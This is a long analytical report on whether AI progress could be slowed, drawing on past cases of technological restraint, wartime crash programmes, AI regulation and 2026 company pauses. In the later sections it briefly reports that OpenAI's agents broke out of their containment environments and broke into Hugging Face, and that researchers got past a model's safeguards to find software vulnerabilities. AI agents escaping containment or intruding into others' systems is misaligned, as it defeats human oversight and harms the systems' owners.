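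In some countries, voters or politicians stopped nuclear power after an accident abroad. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, describes how Italy shut all its reactors by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum. Germany decided in 2011 to close its own after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Closing half of them added about $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Unlike the cancelled American orders, these plants were already built and still worth running, so poor economics can't explain the decision.

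### Supersonic flight, modified crops and genetic research

Concorde, a British-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1976. The US Congress had already stopped funding a larger American rival in 1971, after a campaign about its cost, noise and pollution. In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Higher oil prices then hurt Concorde, which burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they retired it in 2003. No supersonic airliner has carried passengers since, although President Trump ordered an end to the overland ban in 2025. The Soviet Union faced no comparable public campaign, yet it withdrew its own supersonic airliner after about seven months of passenger flights. This suggests technical and commercial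 problems could have ended supersonic travel even without a ban.

Genetically modified crops were profitable, and opposition held them back only in some places. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. European governments stopped approving new ones in 1998, after the "mad cow" crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. Approvals resumed in 2004, but the only modified crop that farmers in the European Union still grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Since 2015, more than half of the member states have banned cultivation. Farmers elsewhere were growing about 190 million hectares of modified crops by 2019, and Europe imports large amounts of modified soya as animal feed.

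A moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months and probably delayed the field by a year or two at most. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied worldwide. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that grew stricter with the risk, while still deferring the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US government set rules for the research it funded, and it loosened them within a few years as the feared dangers failed to appear. By 1978 a company had used the method to make human insulin.

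Restraint on human cloning has lasted for decades. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and many governments soon banned the use of cloning to create a child. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. The method remains dangerous, and very few people want a cloned child.

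The norm against heritable gene editing, which makes changes that children can pass on, is weaker. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other group is known to have repeated the experiment. Demand is limited here as well, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead.

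### How common is restraint?

AI Impacts collects cases like these to learn when people give up a valuable technology because of harms to others. It finds them by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, according to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. By October 2023, its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that AI Impacts had investigated and eleven more that it considered plausible, including modified crops and human genetic engineering.

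This method can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The list leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to stop, as well as ideas that researchers dropped so early that nobody remembers them. A forecaster would need to count both kinds of case to estimate the chance that a campaign against a new technology succeeds.

Many abandoned technologies were also unprofitable for the people who could have built them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* investigates nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but no company could charge the world for a cooler climate. Faster Covid-19 vaccine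 trials could have saved thousands of lives without necessarily earning the manufacturers much more. Even for nuclear power, AI Impacts estimates that cheaper American reactors would save $16 billion a year if they replaced coal, but close to nothing if they replaced gas. It considers uncertainty about who would have profited the biggest reason to doubt its cases.

Germany's nuclear plant closures and Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops are stronger evidence that outside events can slow a technology, because someone was losing money in both cases. Neither stopped the technology worldwide.

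### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The six cases differ in who could build the technology, who wanted to buy it and whether its developers agreed to hold back.

| Technology | Delay | Reach | Few, visible producers | Strong commercial demand | Agreed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 35 years without a lasting new start | One country | Yes | Not after 1974 | No |
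| Supersonic airliners | No service since 2003 | Worldwide | Yes | No | No |
| Modified crops in Europe | 6 years for approvals, about 28 for most cultivation | One region | Few seed companies, many farms | Yes, elsewhere | Only in Europe |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Worldwide | Few laboratories | Not yet | Yes |
| Human cloning | Since the 1990s | Worldwide | No | No | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | Since the 2010s | Worldwide, with one known breach | No | Little | Yes |

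None of these cases combines strong commercial demand with a long worldwide halt. Among the cases AI Impacts lists but has not investigated, the closest to an exception is chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict these profitable gases, and later to phase them out. But manufacturers could sell substitutes, and there is no obvious substitute for more capable AI.

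Demand is the main reason to expect shorter delays for AI than for nuclear power. AI Impacts expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create than builders of nuclear reactors could. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win support for strict rules. Strong demand can disappear quickly, though. Utilities ordered a record number of reactors because they assumed that electricity use would keep growing at 7% a year, but two years later they had almost stopped ordering them. AI developers also commit money to large buildings based on growth forecasts, but their projects take far less time than a reactor, so they can correct a bad forecast sooner.

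The production of frontier AI looks more like that of nuclear power, because a few companies train the most capable models in data centres too big to hide. But an inspector can tell what a half-built reactor is for, whereas AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Rivals can also copy methods and finished models, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips they need, so rules that cover every frontier developer today could miss some a few years later.

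Limits on use held nuclear power back partly because building fewer reactors gave the industry fewer chances to find cheaper and safer designs. Blocking sales of AI products would deprive developers of revenue and data, but they could still test new models and use them for research. A sales ban would therefore probably delay new models less than a ban on new reactors delayed better reactors.

Norms can restrain a technology with little help from law, but they are easiest to establish while a field is new and small. Climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years. AI already has a large literature and many people whose careers depend on it, so a similar taboo would be hard to start now. A serious accident could still change opinion quickly. Germany had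 planned to extend the lives of its reactors, but within months of the Fukushima disaster in Japan it decided to close them all.

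## Which past technologies were sped up by war or crisis?

During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb, mass-produced radar and learned to make penicillin in large quantities. In 2020, companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year. Each of these technologies probably arrived several years earlier than it would have without the emergency. But scientists had made the central discoveries before most of the funding came, and crash programmes that started without such discoveries have mostly disappointed.

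### Four programmes that worked

Nobody can rerun history without the emergency, so the dates in the last column are rough judgments.

| Technology | Science beforehand | Money and people | Time taken | Probable date without the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fission discovered in 1938, no chain reaction yet | $2.2 billion, about 125,000 workers at the peak | 3 years 7 months from the all-out start to the first test | 1950s |
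| Microwave radar | Working long-wave radar, a new British microwave source | Over $100 million for research, 4,000 staff at the main laboratory | 2 months to a rooftop test, about 2 years to mature technology | A few years later |
| Penicillin | Purified, but only in tiny amounts | $30 million for factories, about 20 firms | 3 years to supply the D-Day landings | Late 1940s |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Years of work on coronaviruses and vaccine methods | $13 billion in 2020, six company teams | 11 months from genetic sequence to authorisation | About 2024, at the previous record pace |

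The outbreak of war did not by itself start a crash programme for the atomic bomb. President Roosevelt appointed a uranium committee in 1939, but in mid-1941 its research still cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Some officials in charge doubted that scarce physicists should work on uranium at all (Gross and Sampat, 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*). After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, Roosevelt told the scientists to go as fast as possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the final cost at 15 times an early estimate of $148 million. In its peak year, the project took 0.4% of American GDP.

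Ord (2022) calls the atomic bomb "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers attempted one during the war. German chemists had discovered fission, but the German project never grew beyond research. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed used the Manhattan Project's costs and staffing to conclude that a uranium bomb was technically and economically out of Germany's reach. War and good physicists were therefore not enough to produce a bomb. But since all five countries were at war, comparing them reveals more about the effect of resources than the effect of war.

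Britain's later programme gives a better idea of the peacetime pace. It began in January 1947, employed scientists who had helped to build the American bomb, and produced a successful test in October 1952, almost six years later. An America at peace would not have known that a bomb could work and would have had less reason to hurry, so a first test in the 1950s seems likely. Wellerstein (2014) warns in *A bomb without Einstein?* that nobody can know what would have followed if one fact about the past had been different, so any such estimate deserves caution.

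War did less to speed up the invention of radar, because several countries already had working sets in 1939. Those sets mostly used long radio waves and needed large antennas. In autumn 1940 a British mission brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a small device that made compact, precise radar possible by generating powerful microwaves. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened its Radiation Laboratory that November with perhaps 20 scientists, and by January they were testing a set from MIT's roofs. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment. Airlines and weather forecasters would eventually have wanted microwave radar too, but they could not have paid for development on that scale.

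Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, began in May 2020. A new vaccine normally takes ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. That figure is a poor estimate of how long the Covid-19 vaccines would have taken without the programme, because vaccines that nobody urgently needs can go years without funding. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

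Warp Speed also deserves only part of the credit. Moderna had begun human trials in March, before the programme existed, and Pfizer paid for its own trials, though it had a large advance order. High infection rates shortened the trials, because researchers can't measure a vaccine's protection until enough volunteers fall ill. Without Warp Speed, the first authorisation might have come only weeks or months later, but with far fewer doses ready.

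### How a crash programme saves time

In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), Gross and Sampat argue that, for some problems, the wider American wartime research effort is a better model than the Manhattan Project. The Office of Scientific Research and Development ran most of that effort. The office's penicillin work cost about a fifth as much as its early fission research and used nearly every method that crash programmes are known for.

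1. Officials put the problem in the hands of people with the right experience. In July 1941 Howard Florey, whose Oxford team had purified penicillin, came to the United States for help, and a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in growing moulds took up the work. Kenneth Raper, who worked there, recalled in an oral history quoted by UW–Madison that yields rose from about 4 units per millilitre to 40 by Christmas. Better strains, including one from a cantaloupe and mutants made with radiation, later reached 900.
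2. OSRD backed two rival approaches. While the Peoria laboratory and several companies worked on growing more mould, other teams tried to synthesise the drug chemically. OSRD's medical leaders thought synthesis would be cheaper and easier.
3. Officials suspended some rules and pooled knowledge. They obtained antitrust waivers so that competitors could cooperate, and passed technical reports between them. Firms in the synthesis programme could keep their patents but had to license them to one another at reasonable royalties. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes the government's own access to penicillin patents as, in effect, compulsory licensing.
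4. Companies let OSRD organise all the clinical trials. Its researchers collected reports on more than 10,000 patients, where competing firms might have run many small trials and kept the results to themselves.
5. The government reduced the risk of building factories. It contacted 175 possible producers, chose about 20, found them scarce equipment and gave them tax relief. It also bought most of the wartime output, at prices that covered costs plus a profit. With this support, private firms paid nearly three-quarters of the $30 million spent on factories.

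In 1942 American firms made 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat about 40 patients. By June 1944 they made enough to treat 117,500 patients a month, and a year later nearly 650,000. National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* reports that they made 2.3 million doses in preparation for D-Day.

Pursuing rival methods in parallel saves the most time when nobody knows which will work. Suppose five methods each have an independent 30% chance of success and take two years to test. Testing them all at once gives an 83% chance that at least one works after two years. Testing them one at a time gives the same chance, but the search takes 5.5 years on average.

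The bomb project faced a similar choice among five ways of making nuclear fuel. In 1942 its scientists proposed pilot plants for all five before they had proved any of them. The world's first reactor, which started up that December, would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. In 1943 the project dropped two of the five methods, including the centrifuge. Engineers did not develop practical centrifuges until the 1950s, so Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* is too confident when it argues that another six months would certainly have solved the method's problems. The example still illustrates the risk of dropping options early.

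Starting a later stage before an earlier one has finished can save time too. Suppose a factory takes a year and $1 billion to build, and the product has a 60% chance of passing its final trial. Building the factory during the trial saves up to a year but wastes $400 million on average. A government facing a pandemic should take that risk, even if a company might not.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. They ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on studies of earlier vaccines made by the same method. Every company that had reached the final trial phase by January 2021 began it before finishing the first phase. One company cut its review of data between phases from the usual six months to three weeks. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They still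 ran the large final trials, which showed about 95% efficacy for the first two vaccines.

### Programmes that disappointed

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in six years. Doctors made progress against a few cancers, such as childhood leukaemia, but the overall American cancer death rate, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. In 1971, researchers did not know which genes drive cancer, and they first identified a cancer-causing mutation in a human gene in 1982.

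Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent about $400 million over ten years on computers meant to reason with logical rules and understand ordinary language. Its engineers built working parallel machines, but commercial computers improved so fast that few customers had reason to buy specialised ones. The project alarmed the US government, which responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. This military programme spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and fast computers. One goal was a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield. By the late 1980s its prototype could follow a road slowly, but it could not cope with shadows or rough ground. Autonomous vehicles first completed a long desert course in 2005.

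Both computing programmes produced useful hardware and trained many researchers, but neither came close to its goals for AI. They relied heavily on hand-written rules, and computers were too slow for the methods that later succeeded. The neural network that set off the current AI boom in 2012 trained for about a week on two graphics cards. Each card was nominally several hundred times as fast as the best supercomputer of 1985. More money in the 1980s could have paid for more prototypes, but not for that much computing power.

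These failures suggest that success depends largely on how mature the science is. Penicillin offers the best test, because OSRD backed both growing the mould and synthesising the drug during the same war. Growing the mould built on an existing industry. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* explains that the drug company Pfizer had used another mould to make citric acid since 1919. The chemists trying to synthesise penicillin did not know the molecule's structure at first. Some had promised results within months, but nobody succeeded until 1957. Similarly, OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 possible malaria drugs, but the one that soldiers ended up using had been on sale before the war.

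A technology's maturity, though, is much easier to judge afterwards. OSRD's medical leaders expected the wrong penicillin programme to succeed, and uranium looked like a poor bet to some experts in 1941. Other conditions matter too. The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb and the Apollo moon landings with American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The bomb and Apollo each had one clear goal and a government customer, while energy researchers had to satisfy private buyers and pursue several, sometimes conflicting, goals. But energy research also received a much smaller share of GDP, so the comparison can't separate the effects of unclear goals and less money.

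### What could a crash programme add to AI?

AI is now a better candidate for a crash programme than it was in 1983. Developers have methods that keep producing more capable models, and they can measure progress on many tasks. They may only need to extend those methods to reach a milestone such as the Automated Coder, much as penicillin makers improved a mould that already worked. If a more demanding milestone requires a new idea, the war on cancer may be the closer precedent.

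Crash programmes mainly relieve shortages of money and coordination, and AI already attracts enormous private spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or well over $30 billion today. Several American technology companies each spend more than that in a single year, mostly on data centres. They also use some similar methods without government direction, competing to develop better models and building data centres before those models exist. Proposals for a state AI programme that rely on the Manhattan Project as a precedent therefore probably overestimate what more money would achieve.

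AI companies keep many of their methods secret and probably repeat one another's failed experiments. If they pooled their results, as the penicillin makers did, they could make faster progress with the same number of chips. But a government that merged them into a single project could lose some of that benefit, because fewer teams would be trying different approaches.

Physical shortages are harder to overcome. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. At one factory, staff waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. The government gave priority to 18 supply contracts, which helped vaccine makers partly by moving them ahead of other customers. A government could likewise direct scarce chips to an AI programme much sooner than it could get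 more made.

That priority draws researchers away from other fields. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), Gross and Sampat treat the disruption of other research as one of the main trade-offs in such programmes. War can also slow the favoured technology itself. Shortages and air raids hampered British penicillin production, according to *Alexander Fleming*, while American factories were out of the bombers' range.

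## Has regulation measurably slowed frontier AI?

Regulation has delayed some AI products, mostly in Europe, and in June 2026 a US government order took one frontier model off the market for nearly three weeks. There is no clear sign so far that any law has slowed the development of more capable models. Most rules apply to products, and the available measurements would probably miss a small effect on training or research.

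### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, saying they must use outside experts to test such models and monitor them after release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU has postponed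 its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027 at the earliest.

California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Amodei runs Anthropic, which supported the laws. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many publicly available services to pass a security assessment and register, but exempt models that developers don't offer to the public.

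| Rules | Reporting | Testing | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and serious incidents | Required for the most capable models | Commission can restrict access | Copyright policy and data summary |
| California (since January 2026), New York (from January 2027), Illinois | Safety procedures and critical incidents | Developers disclose their tests | No approval needed | No direct limit |
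| China's 2023 rules | Registration | Security assessment | Many services need both first | Data must come from lawful sources |

None of these laws limits the size of a training run or makes developers ask permission to start one. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying the EU will not apply the AI Act while a company is testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market.

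The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI, and Congress has not overridden the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override them since December 2025. None of these is a statute. Pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker version before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it.

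In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, a state lawmaker, an industry lobbyist and a privacy campaigner all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law soon (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

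### Looking for an effect on capability

AI capabilities have improved at least as fast since the rules took effect as before, so regulation does not appear to have slowed AI sharply. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Epoch AI's capability index has kept rising by about 14 points a year, and METR found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025.

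These figures make it unlikely that regulation has slowed AI by more than other forces have sped it up. They can't show how fast AI would have progressed without the rules. A small effect would be hard to see. If regulation cut the index's growth by 5%, the index would grow by 0.7 points less each year, and the shortfall would take about ten years to match the seven-point uncertainty in a single model's score. If regulation had halved the growth rate, the shortfall would have reached seven points in one year, and researchers comparing many models would probably have noticed.

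Economists usually handle this problem by comparing companies that a law covers with similar companies that it doesn't. Frontier AI has no good comparison group. The leading American developers have to comply with California's law and sell in Europe, while Chinese developers face their own rules and a shortage of advanced chips. Companies may also change their behaviour before a law takes effect, which makes it unclear when a change in the trend should appear.

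Relocation is also a poor test of regulation's effect. The AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, so they can't escape it by moving their offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under California's law, but that doesn't show whether regulation has deterred people from founding AI companies in Europe.

Compliance costs look small next to what frontier developers spend. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet and don't concern the training of frontier models. But compliance for even a thousand such systems would cost about €29 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the $30 billion or more that several technology companies each spend on data centres and other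 investments. Compliance for a single system would take about 3% of a start-up's €1 million budget.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from the American technology industry. CCIA, a lobby group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of the projected saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and CCIA chose the adoption and productivity assumptions itself. Even if the estimate is right, it mostly measures a delay in using AI.

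### Late releases in Europe

Release dates provide the clearest evidence of an effect. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?* summarises a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, of 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its EU releases, and Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late.

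GovAI says data protection law is the main regulatory obstacle, particularly for models that handle images, audio or live video. Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU, yet had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. The AI Act is too recent to have caused many of these cases. Companies that dislike a rule have a reason to blame it for a late launch, so the figure of 56 may be too high.

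Late releases slow capability progress mainly by reducing revenue, and the effect is probably tiny. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a tenth of that comes from new releases that arrive 71 days late, and customers pay nothing while they wait. The developer loses about 0.4% of a year's revenue. If its compute shrinks by the same percentage and normally grows fourfold a year, it falls behind by one day. Withholding those releases for the whole year would put it about five days behind.

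### What studies of data protection law found

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data, has applied since May 2018, and economists have measured some of its effects.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. The study covered only the first few months after the change. It may also overstate the total loss of investment, because an investor who moves money from a European start-up to an American one both lowers European investment and raises the American investment it is compared with.

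*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because developers sell apps worldwide, the study had no clean comparison group outside the law's reach. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had such a group in similar American companies. It found that European companies stored 26% less data in the cloud and did 15% less processing there.

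Together these studies provide good evidence that a broad law can reduce investment and the number of new products in a region, but much less evidence about its effect on the most capable AI models. GDPR affected huge numbers of small companies that depended on personal data, whereas a few very large companies, mostly outside Europe, develop frontier AI. A European start-up's failure to get funding delays frontier AI only if the start-up would have found something that those companies don't soon find themselves.

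### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was offered to selected partners. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this timeline, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that the Trump administration imposed the controls. The government therefore caused the suspension, although its order did not explicitly require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

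Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's security team reportedly told the White House (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks such requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The company did not change the core model, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

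The order may have affected development because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it also covered the company's own foreign employees. Any who had been using the new models for research would have lost access to them but could still use Anthropic's other models, so the direct delay to research was probably well under 18 days. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic has since replaced it with Fable 5.2. These launches would be stronger evidence that the order caused little delay if outsiders knew when Anthropic had originally planned them.

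The threat of another suspension could matter more. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on release protocols for future models, and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). According to *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. Even then, developers could keep training models for internal use.

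### Delayed use and delayed capability

Self-driving cars show that regulators can delay the use of a technology for years without stopping its development. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that regulation delayed Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, by about five years. Waymo could keep testing its cars on public roads while it waited for permission to carry paying passengers without a driver, so the technology kept improving, but the company lost revenue and some driving data.

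A rule's effect on AI capability would depend on whether it also covered a company's internal use of its models. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5. Suppose new models kept coming at that pace and each had to pass a 30-day review. If staff could use the model during the review, customers would wait 30 days but research would hardly slow. If they couldn't, researchers would spend 30 of every 84 days working with the previous model. Even then, research would be delayed by much less than 30 days per model, because the previous model could still do much of the same work.

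### Could regulation save time?

Critics argue that compliance burdens small companies and slows the cycle of releasing, testing and improving products. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that large firms can pay for reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluation, while smaller laboratories often cannot. The GDPR studies support this worry for start-ups in general. But California's law applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few small companies can afford. Amodei, who wants stricter rules now, concedes that laws written before the risks were clear could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

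Supporters of regulation reply that it can prevent accidents that would lead to harsher limits. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the accident hurt Cruise much more than it hurt the technology. In the Fable 5 suspension, a government acted even faster against AI, over a flaw that the developer considered minor.

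A law that slows progress by 1% for five years delays it by about 18 days. The law would save time overall if it reduced the chance of a one-year halt by more than five percentage points. Nobody has measured either effect. Reporting rules place little burden on companies, but they prevent accidents only if companies know what their models are doing and someone acts on the reports. The AI Act did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. Virkkunen told reporters in November that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission had responded by sending OpenAI and Anthropic more questions.

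## How likely is a deliberate pause, and how long could it last?

No current law requires AI developers to stop training models. But in 2026 companies stopped some of their own work for weeks at a time, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on AI progress. Some of these proposals call for a pause, which halts the training or improvement of frontier models, while others call for pacing, which only slows development. A year-long halt would probably need the US government to impose it on every leading American company, and a halt of several years would need China to agree.

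### What companies have stopped so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

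In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter did not commit any company to stop anything.

The first halts followed within weeks, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them.

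| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Other training | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No end date announced at the start |
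| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and product launches | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI described the August halt in *Path to Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said the September halt came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better and improve its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend). It says no incident prompted the decision. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and will move more than 100 others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*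 reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Outsiders can't check the length of this delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes that objection but accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

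Even if the whole six weeks were lost, the delay would be too short to show up in Epoch AI's capability index. But a company acting alone risks its position if it stops for much longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic once held back a model for longer, keeping Mythos from release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. But this delayed only the model's release, since Anthropic had already trained it.

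Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors welcomed the decision, though it does suggest that the delay did not frighten them. A year without a new model would probably worry them more, because the company had just raised $81 billion from the public.

### Ways to slow or stop development

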